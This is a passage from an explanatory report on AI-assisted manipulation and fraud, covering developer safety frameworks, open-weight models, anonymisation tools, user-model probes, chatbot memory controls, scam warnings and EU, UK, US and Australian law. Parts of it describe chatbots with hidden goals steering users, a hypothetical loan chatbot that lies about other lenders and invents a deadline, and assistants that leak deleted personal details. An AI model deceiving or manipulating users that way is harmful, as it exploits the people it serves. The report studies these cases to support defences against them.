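Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) again assesses harmful manipulation and includes testing by outside organisations. Its separate tests of safeguards, including how well they resist attempts to get around them, cover cyber attacks and weapons but not manipulation. The report therefore provides no comparable evidence of how well the safeguards would stop someone from using the model to manipulate people. The framework requires such tests only for models that reach a threshold, so manipulation may have been omitted because Gemini 4 Argon stayed below it.

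### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, OpenAI made persuasion one of four tracked risks and committed not to release any model that still rated "high" after safeguards. It rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion in 2024. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* uses the persuasion section of GPT-4o's safety document as its main case study and argues that such documents are accountable only if a reader can follow the steps from test to result, threshold and safeguard.

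In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework, saying that it did not meet the criteria. The framework was reserved for severe harm, which OpenAI defined as either the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI planned to address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

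Anthropic had reached a similar position for a different reason. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but set no threshold, because the company thought the capability was not yet well enough understood.

The case for OpenAI's decision is that models would reach a threshold for extreme persuasion too late for it to help with fraud. In the week-long experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet already won more trust than briefly trained humans. Investigating misuse addresses harm that models can do now, and OpenAI's reports show that these investigations do find scam networks.

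The argument against relying on investigations is that a company's investigators can find misuse only on its own service, and only after it has started. Tests before release could show whether each new model manipulates people more effectively than the last, and publishing the results would let outsiders check them. OpenAI could keep running such tests without treating persuasion as a catastrophic risk.

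For a person facing a scammer, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks differ less than they seem to, because both apply only to harm on a severe scale. The FBI put reported losses from all internet crime in 2025 at $20.9 billion, far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Both companies therefore leave ordinary fraud to their usage rules, refusal training, filters and bans.

### Models that anyone can download

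Most of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model on its own computers, so they are much weaker for open-weight models. Google DeepMind warns that releasing a model's weights (its parameters) may let people remove any safeguard the developer trained into the model or added around it.

| Safeguard | What happens when an attacker runs the model himself |
| --- | --- |
| Usage rules | A licence can still forbid fraud, but the developer can't see who breaks it |
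| Refusal training | The attacker can weaken or remove it with further training |
| Safety filter | It works only if the attacker chooses to run it |
| Account monitoring | The developer has no account to ban and no conversations to check |
| Tests before release | They still work, but the developer can't recall the model if they missed something |

A developer can sometimes make an open model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. This may work for laboratory methods, which appear in fairly few specialised texts. It is much less promising for manipulation, because a model can learn how people win trust from novels, letters, advertisements and everyday conversation, and it needs the same material to write well.

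Better safeguards on commercial models can't stop attackers from using open models, which are already good enough for much of what attackers want. Czybik and colleagues used open models to write the tailored phishing emails that got 10% of recipients to click, and Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

Safeguards can still make fraud less convenient. The scam workers in the interviews used ChatGPT every day, even though free alternatives existed, presumably because it was easy to use and wrote well in many languages. Running a large model requires expensive hardware and someone who knows how to set it up. Many attackers would have to rent one from a hosting company, which has their account and payment details and possibly logs. The hosting company could do much of the monitoring that the original developer can't.

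Open weights can also help guard against manipulation. Chen and colleagues could examine a chatbot's internal representation of the user only because Meta had published the model's weights. Someone who runs a model on her own computer also keeps her conversations away from companies that might use them to sell her things.

Google DeepMind may release a model's weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. When it decides whether a model is safe enough to offer to the public, it may also consider whether other companies already offer similar models with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. That reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer followed it, each could point to the least protected model available as a reason not to strengthen its own model's safeguards.

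## Tools that protect the targeted person

A developer can do little about an attacker who runs an open model on his own computer, so the target needs protections she can use herself. She can remove clues about herself from what she writes, or inspect and correct what a chatbot has inferred about her. Software or training may also help her recognise a fraud while it is happening.

### Why removing names and places is not enough

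Most anonymisation software looks for particular kinds of words, such as names and addresses, and blanks them out. Staab and colleagues ran a commercial Microsoft tool of this kind on the Reddit comments from their inference study. They set it to remove places, organisations, events, dates, ages, numbers, sums of money and people, including words such as "husband". GPT-4's accuracy at inferring the commenters' locations fell only from about 86% to 55%.

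The tool worked best where people had stated a fact outright. The table groups the five traits tested (location, age, occupation, place of birth and income) by how hard the human labellers found them to work out.

| Difficulty for a human | GPT-4 accuracy on original text | Accuracy after removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
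| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Accuracy also fell a lot at level 4, where the clue was often something a person would have to look up, such as the name of a local event, and the tool removes those names. The level 5 percentages are consistent with a group of only 13 cases, so the drop there probably comes from a single answer.

In the gardening forum example, this sort of tool might blank out "third bank holiday" because it refers to a date. It would leave "on nights" and "school run", which are stronger clues to the writer's job and age.

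### Rewriting a text until the guesses fail

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, turned the attack into a defence. Their method repeats three steps:

1. One model reads the text and guesses the writer's traits, giving its reasons.
2. Another model receives the text and the guesses, and rewrites the parts that gave the traits away.
3. The guessing model tries again, seeing only the new version.

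The process stops when the guesses fail or after a set number of rounds. The gardener's post might become "My tomatoes got too much water again. I've been busy, so I don't get out there much."

The researchers tested this on 426 of the Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 making a final attempt to infer the traits.

| Version of the text | Traits GPT-4 inferred correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 86.7% |
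| After Microsoft's tool | 66.3% |
| After three rounds of rewriting by GPT-4 | 45.3% |
| After five rounds | 41.6% |

The guesses are essential to the method. When GPT-4 rewrote the text without them, five rounds protected people less than two rounds with them.

Rewriting hid precise locations much better than broad ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 still named the right country in 46.1% of cases, but the right city in only 1.3%. With Microsoft's tool, it named the right city in 24.6%. Hiding the city makes it harder to deanonymise someone, because a city narrows the search far more than a country does.

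Each round also removes some of the meaning. Fifty people rated how well the rewritten texts preserved the meaning of the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their scores fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three. Microsoft's tool scored 0.47, because it leaves gaps in the sentences. Most raters would have been willing to post 88% of the texts that had gone through three rounds, but only 37% of those from Microsoft's tool.

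These averages obscure cases where the request depends on the clue. Someone who asks how to water tomatoes while working nights can't remove the night shifts and still get a useful answer. The woman asking a budgeting app about her credit card likewise can't leave out her income and debts.

Defence also costs more than attack. Each round cost up to 3.5 cents per comment, so three rounds for a typical profile of 11 comments would cost up to about $1.20, compared with roughly 4 cents to infer the traits. The difference hardly matters to someone protecting only her own posts, but it would matter to a forum that wanted to protect everyone's.

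The more serious weakness is that a post that hides its author's traits from GPT-4 may reveal them to a better model released later, and the post can stay online for years. Models can also guess some traits from stereotypes. A model may guess that someone discussing lipstick is a woman even after every direct sign of the writer's sex has been removed.

### Can people judge what they reveal?

A rewriting tool helps only people who think to use it. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025; later published by Wang and Feamster, 2026) tested whether people notice the risk. In the study, 240 Americans read short artificial comments, each of which let a model infer one of eight traits. They rated how likely a model was to infer each trait, then tried to rewrite the comment to hide the one it actually revealed.

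On average, participants spotted 48% of the revealed traits, compared with 40% for random guessing. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%), so they usually thought a comment that revealed the writer's job was safe. Frequent chatbot users did no better than the others.

| Who rewrote the comment | Rewrites that blocked the inference |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 50% |
| Participants | 28% |
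| Rescriber, replacing personal details with placeholders | 24% |
| Rescriber, replacing them with more general words | 12% |

Rescriber is a research tool for removing personal information from prompts. Its two success rates cover only the 78% of comments in which it found something to remove, so the rates across all comments were about 19% and 9%. It was built to remove personal details that are stated outright, but these comments mostly just hinted at them.

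Participants knew which trait to hide before they began rewriting, but someone writing an ordinary post has to notice the risk first. If noticing the risk and rewriting successfully are independent, they would protect about 13% of such posts (0.48 × 0.28).

Rewrites failed when they changed the wording but kept the clue. One participant changed a taxi driver's comment about driving people around to one about giving them rides, which still revealed the job. ChatGPT removed the driving altogether. In another case, ChatGPT changed a Munich palace to "a famous palace" but kept the references to its executed monarch and ornate halls, while a participant hid all three clues.

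Wang and colleagues also compared strategies in a sample of 124 rewrites. Paraphrasing was the most common and worked 37% of the time. Deleting the clue worked 63% of the time, making it more general 67%, and making it ambiguous 71%. These rates overstate how often rewrites succeed in general, because the researchers picked about as many successes as failures. The ranking is more useful, although only about 14 of the rewrites used ambiguity.

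Software could check each message before the user sends it. Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, which predicts what ChatGPT would save to memory from a message, warns the user and suggests another wording. More than 94% of its suggestions kept sensitive information from being linked to the user while preserving the purpose of the request. However, the researchers could only imitate ChatGPT's memory system, and the entries their version produced were about 60% similar to the real ones, so the tool might do worse in practice.

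### Reading the user model with a linear probe

Hiding a user's traits from a chatbot often makes its answers worse. Another option is to let the chatbot build a profile of the user and then show her that profile.

A linear probe is a classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. At each point in a text, a layer of Llama-2-Chat-13B represents the text so far as a list of 5,120 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total, z, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). For example, if the list had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the weights were (1.2, 0.4, −2), the total would be 2.4 − 0.4 − 1 = 1, which gives a probability of about 73%. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels on a set of conversations.

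Chen and colleagues trained separate probes for categories such as "older adult" and "college and beyond". The best ones were 94% to 98% accurate on simulated users. The researchers trained a second set to change the user model. Adding a multiple of a probe's weights to the internal state pushes the user model towards that probe's category. They did this for 30 questions per trait, once in each direction, and GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the directions 93% to 100% of the time.

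One dashboard shows, next to the conversation, the chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a confidence level for each. If an estimate is wrong, the user can set it to the right value, and the chatbot answers again.

Nineteen people used the system to plan a party outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. Estimates of their age, gender and education became more accurate as each conversation went on, with an average accuracy of 78% after six turns.

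That figure is less impressive than it looks because the participants varied little in age and education. All 19 had degrees, and probably all were between 18 and 64, which the dashboard treats as a single age group. Eleven were women, so a dashboard that always showed "adult, college and beyond, female" would have been right about 86% of the time. The study therefore shows that the estimates improved during a conversation, but not that they were accurate. They were also less accurate for women (58.6% over all turns) than for men (70.4%).

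The dashboard was more convincing as a guide to the chatbot's behaviour. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had taken him for a woman. When he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened a ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Three people got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Someone who saw only the answers the chatbot gave her would have had little chance of noticing any of this.

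Participants strongly wanted to see the user model (6.1 out of 7) and to control it (6.0), although five found looking at it uncomfortable. Corrections may also have side effects, since Holmov and colleagues found that editing one trait often changed the model's answers about other traits.

### What followed the dashboard

Choi, Huang and colleagues later trained decoders that turn a model's internal activity into statements about the user (*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, 2025). A probe can detect only the categories it was trained on, whereas a decoder might reveal something outside a preset list, for example that the model represents its user as paranoid. The decoders worked better than asking the model directly.

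Other displays show the chatbot's character instead of the user's. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tracked six traits in a small open model, including flattery, empathy and romantic tone. In a randomised study with 246 people, those who saw a display were better at predicting and judging the chatbot's behaviour, and less overconfident. The effect was modest (0.36 standard deviations). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with the display would score higher than one without it about 60% of the time. A display that changed during the conversation worked better than a fixed one.

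Better predictions may not change what people do. In an earlier experiment, *Neural Transparency* (2025), people saw the predicted traits of a chatbot they were designing. They revised the chatbot's instructions about as often as people who saw no display (1.64 versions versus 1.58) and sent it about as many messages. The experiment had only 80 participants and could have missed a small effect. Nobody has shown that a display makes people leave a chatbot that is manipulating them.

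*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes a "Latent Mirror" that would let users see which past conversations led to a chatbot's inferences about them, and change those inferences. The tool is a design idea and not an existing product.

### Why a manipulative operator would not offer a dashboard

*Language Models Model Us* points out that sophisticated deception depends on a model of the user, so an operator with a hidden goal has good reasons to keep that model out of sight. A budgeting app that displayed "anxious about debt, likely to accept the first offer" would alert the user it was trying to steer, and she could change the entry to make the app's approach less effective.

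A dashboard needs access to the model's internal activity, which a user of someone else's service doesn't have. A dishonest operator could offer a dashboard but leave out the revealing entries. Even with no entries left out, the dashboard would show what the model has inferred about the user, but not what the operator has told it to sell.

Users who can export their chats can get part of the same benefit without the operator's help. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that reads a person's ChatGPT history, lists what a model could infer from it and links each inference to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences about themselves and judged 77% accurate.

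Most of the 18 people reacted with curiosity, but 14 found at least one inference uncomfortable. Inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising scored 1.7 out of 5 for comfort, while those that were neither scored 4.8. People were also much happier for the chatbot's own company to use the inferences (3.75) than for advertisers to do so (2.58). That trust would help a company that used its chatbot to steer people toward a hidden goal. The tool shows what a model could infer, which may differ from what ChatGPT has inferred.

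### Controls over memory

Ordinary users already have a version of these controls in their memory settings. OpenAI lets people view a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, correct it, delete entries or turn memory off. The company says the summary may leave things out. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a detail but does not delete it. To remove a saved fact completely, a user has to delete the memory, the chat it came from and any copy in files or connected apps.

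A temporary chat is simpler because it adds nothing to memory. Notebookcheck reports that since 27 August 2026, users can let a temporary chat draw on existing memories, though by default it still can't.

Zaman and Hoque note that OpenAI told users on its help page in early 2026 that they controlled what ChatGPT remembers, although ChatGPT saves most memories without being asked.

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested whether such controls work in five commercial assistants. They invented people with unusual personal details, had them chat with each assistant, then compared the memory a user can see with what the assistant revealed when asked specific questions. Finally, they deleted everything and asked again.

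| Assistant | Details revealed by questions beyond those in visible memory | Leakage under direct questions after deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 31.3 points | 26.7% |
| Gemini | 30.1 points | 0.0% |
| Copilot | 34.9 points | 23.8% |
| Claude | 0.0 points | 0.6% |
| Replika | 9.6 points | 13.4% |

The gap in the middle column averaged 21 percentage points. Gemini and Copilot displayed none of the stored details in this test. With less direct questions, all five assistants revealed some deleted details, including Gemini (2.9%).

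The results for deletion are less certain than those for visible memory. An assistant might guess a common detail, such as whether someone drinks alcohol, without remembering it. OpenAI says that deletions may not take effect immediately, so a later check might find less. But ChatGPT still revealed details that would be hard to guess, such as a specific bowel disease.

Pasting text into an assistant can accidentally add personal details to its memory. When the invented users pasted text containing phrases such as "remember this", Copilot stored 25 percentage points more of their details and Claude 16 points more. Stored details can also reach other people. In another test, Gemini wrote emails to an outside recipient on a user's behalf, and 71% of the details appeared in at least one email, including a home address and a mother's maiden name. An attacker would need this kind of information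 to impersonate a bank or a relative.

### Scam warnings on phones and in messaging apps

A timely warning may help someone recognise a scam even if she hasn't hidden her traits or checked a chatbot's memory. Google added Scam Detection to its Messages app in 2025. The feature runs on the phone and looks for suspicious patterns in conversations with people outside the user's contacts.

Software on the target's phone can recognise romance-baiting more easily than a model's developer can, because the phone receives the request for money as well as the affectionate messages, whether a person or a model wrote them. Because the check runs on the phone, nobody has to read the target's messages. The main weakness is that scammers often move the conversation to another app, which the software may not be able to access.

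People may ignore even an accurate warning, for example if they have spent two months falling in love with the scammer. The best way to test whether warnings help would be to switch them on for a random half of users and compare how much money each half loses. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that warnings on suspicious emails reduced dangerous clicks. Detailed warnings worked no better than short ones. These results may not carry over to romance scams, because an email warning arrives before any relationship has formed.

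An AI assistant could also read a conversation and point out manipulation. Manipulative phrases are a poor guide to whether manipulation is working, so the assistant would probably do better to look for facts that are harder to disguise, such as a request for money from someone the user has never met.

### Labels on AI-written messages

Labeling a message as AI-written does not seem to make people more resistant to it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments for various policies. Some were told that an AI had written the argument, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. Most believed the labels, but the arguments changed views by about the same amount in all three groups. Matz and colleagues had found much the same with personality-matched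 advertisements.

This null result concerns honest arguments, which a reader can judge without knowing who wrote them. In a romance scam, the scammer lies about who is writing, so a label could matter much more. But an attacker who copies a model's text into a messaging app will not add a label, so labels help most with honest operators, who are the least likely to run scams.

### Phishing training and advance warnings

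Many employers send staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system. Over eight months and ten fake campaigns, trained staff failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff. Most people spent less than a minute on the lesson. Lain and colleagues found no benefit from such lessons, which may even have made people in their study more likely to click, perhaps by giving them a false sense of security.

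For comparison, having a model tailor an email raised clicks by 6.1 points in the experiment by Czybik and colleagues. The two studies involved different people and emails, but tailoring seems to add considerably more risk than this kind of training removes.

Warnings about a particular scam have done better. *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* (Scheibe, Notthoff and colleagues, 2014) describes a field experiment with past fraud victims. The researchers warned them about one scam, and two or four weeks later a former telemarketer phoned them with a mock version of that scam or a different one. In both cases, the warning made people less likely to accept the offer outright. People warned about the same scam were more likely to refuse flatly than those warned about a different one, but the same-scam warning had lost some of its effect by four weeks. A romance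 scam can last for months before anyone mentions money, so a single warning at the start may wear off before the target needs it.

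## Legal duties on AI companies, platforms and banks

Privacy tools and scam warnings leave targets to do most of the work of protecting themselves. The law can shift some of that work to the companies that hold their data, run the chatbots, carry the messages and move the money. Fraud is already a crime almost everywhere, so most of the newer rules apply to these companies.

| Step of an attack | Main rules | Status in December 2026 |
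| --- | --- | --- |
| Learn about the target | EU data protection law | In force since 2018 |
| Tailor the approach and win trust | EU ban on manipulative AI systems | In force since February 2025 |
| Tailor the approach and win trust | Duties to disclose that a chatbot is AI | In force in the EU, California and New York |
| Obtain money | Refunds and liability for scams | In force in the UK, from March 2027 in Australia, awaiting a final vote in the EU |

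### When a guess about someone is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In a 2017 case about an exam script, the Court of Justice of the EU held that this includes opinions and assessments if they are about a particular person. A model's guess about a named customer, such as "probably a nurse", is therefore her personal data even if it is wrong.

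Under the GDPR, pseudonymous posts are personal data if someone is reasonably likely to have the means to identify the person behind them, given the cost, the time and the available technology. As AI agents like the one Lermen and colleagues tested make identification cheaper, more of these posts could become personal data without any change to the law.

Article 9 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for sensitive data, which includes data on health, sex life, sexual orientation, ethnicity, religion, political opinions and trade union membership, and genetic and some biometric data. The EU's Court of Justice has also applied it to data that reveals such information indirectly. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of an official's partner can reveal the official's sexual orientation. In 2023, in a case about Meta, it held that the rules apply even if the information revealed is wrong and the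 company was not looking for it. In 2024 it held that an online order for pharmacy-only medicine is health data, even though the customer might be buying it for someone else.

Taken literally, the 2023 judgment could make almost every chat log sensitive, since a good enough model might infer something about health or religion from it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took a narrower view in its 2021 guidelines on targeting social media users. Under those guidelines, data that could support a sensitive inference counts as sensitive only when someone makes that inference. The guidelines are older than all three judgments, so the boundary remains unsettled.

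| Inferred label on a named person | Personal data? | Sensitive data? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Nurse, in her thirties" | Yes | No |
| "Has diabetes" | Yes | Yes, health |
| "Votes for the Greens" | Yes | Yes, political opinion |
| "Lonely", "short of money", "trusts easily" | Yes | Not in themselves |

The last row contains the traits a manipulator would most like to know. Loneliness might count as health data if the label amounted to a diagnosis, but being easy to fool is not on the list.

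Under the GDPR, the operator of a budgeting app needs a legal ground to profile its users, and usually their explicit consent if the profile is sensitive. It must also tell them what it uses the profile for. A woman who enters her income and debts to get a budget does not expect the app to label her "anxious, likely to accept the first offer" and use that label to sell her a loan. The operator would break the law by doing this even if the loan suited her. The GDPR can therefore cover process harm without proof of a loss, and fines go up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

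A fraudster who keeps a file on a stranger also breaks the GDPR, but he will ignore the stranger's request for a copy, and a regulator can't fine him unless it finds him. The GDPR hinders him mainly through the companies whose data he wants. They must keep chat logs secure, delete them when they no longer need them and normally report a breach within 72 hours if it puts people at risk. These duties don't stop him from reading public posts, such as those on a gardening forum.

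### The EU ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques (Article 5(1)(a)) or exploit vulnerable people (Article 5(1)(b)). The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Suppose the budgeting app's user owes €6,000 on her credit card. The chatbot has secret instructions to promote a three-year loan at 30% interest. It falsely tells her that no other lender will accept her and that the offer ends tonight. She could have borrowed the money elsewhere at 9% and paid about €2,300 less in interest.

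| What Article 5(1)(a) requires | The loan chatbot |
| --- | --- |
| Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | Yes, the operator launched it |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Yes, it lies about other lenders and invents a deadline |
| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Very likely, since she can't compare loans she believes are closed to her |
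| The person takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken | Plausible, but hard to prove for one person |
| The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Depends on her circumstances |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intended any manipulation. The Article covers effects as well as aims, although the word "purposefully" seems to limit the ban to operators who mean to manipulate. A chatbot that learned to push the loan because sales were part of its training reward could therefore fall under the ban too.

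It is harder to prove that the app changed a user's decision. In the purchase experiment by Sabour and colleagues, people switched to a harmful option in 61% of decisions when the chatbot had a hidden goal and in 28% when it was neutral. If the app's users behaved the same way, its steering would account for 33 of every 61 harmful choices, but nobody could identify which 33. A regulator could still rely on the overall pattern, because the Article also covers harm that is "reasonably likely".

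The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how to judge significant harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and on how vulnerable the person is. Small harms can add up to significant harm. An extra €2,300 would probably be significant for someone already struggling with debt, whereas a needless €20 fee paid by a wealthy user would probably fall outside the ban. The guidelines set no monetary threshold, and the law firm Arthur Cox notes that they are not binding.

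Article 5(1)(b) applies when a system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even if it uses no manipulative technique. The same conditions of distorted behaviour and significant harm apply. Under the guidelines, heavy debt can be such a situation. If the chatbot told no lies but singled out indebted users for the 30% loan, the case against it could be stronger under this provision.

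Under the guidelines, Article 5(1)(b) does not cover loneliness because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may still break Article 5(1)(a). A companion app that targets lonely people is therefore illegal under these provisions only if it also uses a banned technique. Making users feel guilty for saying goodbye might count as one, but the operator could argue that ten more minutes of chatting is not significant harm.

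Critics object that words such as "appreciably" and "significant" are too vague for a company to know in advance whether it is breaking the law. But EU consumer law has long used similar language about distorted decisions, so courts have practice in applying it. A fixed threshold for financial loss would also be easy to exploit, because an operator could keep each user's loss just below it. Still, the vague wording gives cautious companies a reason to avoid harmless personalisation and makes it easier for bolder ones to argue that they have complied.

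Other laws cover milder cases, so the high threshold matters less than it seems. Under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a trader may not hide that it is selling something if this is likely to lead the average consumer to buy something she otherwise would not. This rule fits the hidden commission and requires no proof of significant harm. In November 2026, *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported new digital fairness rules intended to protect people as well online as offline.

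### Manipulation in the EU code of practice

Article 5 applies to finished systems such as the budgeting app. The AI Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out one way to follow them. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must still comply with the Act another way. The code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

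Developers that follow the code must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control over AI. For each risk, they must work out how the harm might happen in practice, as ALLAI (2025) explains, then estimate its likelihood and severity. If the risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it and assess it again.

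*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives manipulation a firmer place than some developers' own frameworks do. OpenAI, for example, dropped persuasion from its list in 2025. But the Code defines the risk narrowly, as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". A model that helped defraud one pensioner would not meet this definition, although one that helped defraud a million might.

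The definition mentions personalised targeting and long conversations in which people can't detect the influence, so a developer could reasonably include repeated, multi-day tests in its assessment. The duties on developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later, so there is little evidence yet of the code's effects.

### The duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI

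Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required since 2 August 2026 that chatbot users be told they are talking to an AI. California has had a narrower law since 2019 and added one on companion chatbots in 2026. New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025.

| Law | When it requires disclosure | Repeat reminders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious that the system is AI | None |
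| California's bot law | When someone uses a bot's false identity to deceive a person about a sale or a vote | None |
| California's companion law | When a reasonable user would think the chatbot is human | Every three hours for users the operator knows are children |
| New York's companion law | At the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day | Every three hours for everyone |

The New York rule is the simplest to check because it does not depend on what a user might have believed. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In California, a person harmed by a violation of the state's companion chatbot law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Both states also require companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide.

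None of these laws requires operators to disclose what a chatbot is trying to sell. The woman using the budgeting app already knows she is talking to software, so telling her again would not protect her from the loan. An early draft of California's companion law would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people chatting, but legislators removed that provision.

Disclosure rules do even less against organised fraud, because scam workers usually send the model's text themselves. A scammer who automates the whole conversation probably has to disclose this himself, but someone already committing fraud has little reason to obey. In earlier experiments, accurately labelling AI-written arguments did not make them less persuasive. The rules should work best for children and lonely adults who use legitimate companion apps, whose operators have a business to lose.

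### Who made the payment?

A scam victim's legal position depends on who sent the money. The payment is unauthorised if a phishing attacker steals her password and makes the transfer himself, but it is authorised if she makes the transfer, even if a romance scammer deceived her into doing so.

EU law already protects victims of unauthorised payments well. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Payment services* (2026) concerns a Polish woman who was selling something online. She followed a link from a supposed buyer and entered her login details on a copy of her bank's website, and the fraudster took about €700. Her bank refused a refund, claiming gross negligence. In October 2026 the Court ruled that the bank had to refund her by the end of the next business day. The bank could try to recover the money from her afterwards, but it would have to prove her negligence. A bank may withhold the immediate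 refund only if it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud and reports this to the authorities.

Authorised payments are the harder problem, because the bank did what its customer asked. Britain, Australia and the EU each divide the loss differently.

| | UK | Australia | EU reform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | In force since October 2024 | Most duties start on 31 March 2027 | Parliament's final vote is due on 14 December 2026 |
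| Scams with a right to a refund | Most domestic bank transfers to a fraudster | Those in which a regulated company broke its duties | Those in which the fraudster posed as the victim's own bank |
| Banks | The sending and receiving banks each pay half | Liable if at fault | The victim's bank refunds her in full |
| Telecoms firms | Pay nothing | Liable if at fault | Must act against impersonation on their networks |
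| Platforms | Pay nothing | Liable if at fault | Must repay the bank if they ignored a report of the fraud |

For example, a man might meet a scammer on a social network, fall in love over two months and transfer 10,000 in his local currency to a stranger's bank account for a fake investment. In Britain, he would normally get everything back, minus a £100 excess if his bank chose to deduct it, and the sending and receiving banks would each bear about half. In Australia, under current proposals, his bank and the social network would each pay him A$5,000 if both had failed in their duties, but he might get nothing if every company had met them.

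The EU reform would give the victim no special right to a refund, because nobody posed as his bank. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) notes that this right also doesn't cover fraud by people who pose as relatives, police officers or investment advisers. The social network would probably owe nothing either, because platforms would be liable to banks that have refunded a customer, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*.

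Someone deceived by a person posing as a bank employee would be much better off under the new EU rules. If she promptly told her bank and reported the fraud to the police, the bank would have 15 business days to refund her or explain its refusal. It could refuse only if it had good reason to suspect fraud or gross negligence on her part. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, approved the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. The rules apply 21 months after they enter into force, so the refunds are unlikely to begin before late 2028.

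The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to reduce risks such as fraud. In December 2026 the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026).

Australia's framework has the widest reach. According to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*, banks, telecoms firms and digital platforms must prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams, and respond to victims. One complaints body will handle disputes with all of them. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, says the maximum penalty is A$50 million per violation and victims will also be able to sue for damages.

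Draft rules from May 2026 would require banks to check that an account's name matches the intended recipient and to warn customers about particular risks. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports a proposal to refund verified losses below A$3,000 automatically, so that customers with small claims could avoid a long argument about fault. Another proposal would exclude misleading conduct by legitimate businesses from the definition of a scam. The budgeting app would then fall under ordinary consumer law, even if it seriously misled its users.

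### What the British refunds achieved

Only the British scheme has been running long enough to evaluate. It covers authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which the victim makes the transfer herself. The country's payments regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which compared the first year of mandatory refunds with 2023. Losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, and the share of losses that banks refunded rose from 54% to 65%.

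The evaluation had no comparison group, because the rule applied to every bank at once. Its best evidence that the rule caused the improvement is that the most exposed banks improved most. The five that had received the most scam money, relative to their total transfers, cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. This fits the incentive the rule created, since receiving banks had not previously had to pay. But banks with unusually bad figures in one period tend to have better ones in the next anyway, so the pattern probably exaggerates the rule's effect.

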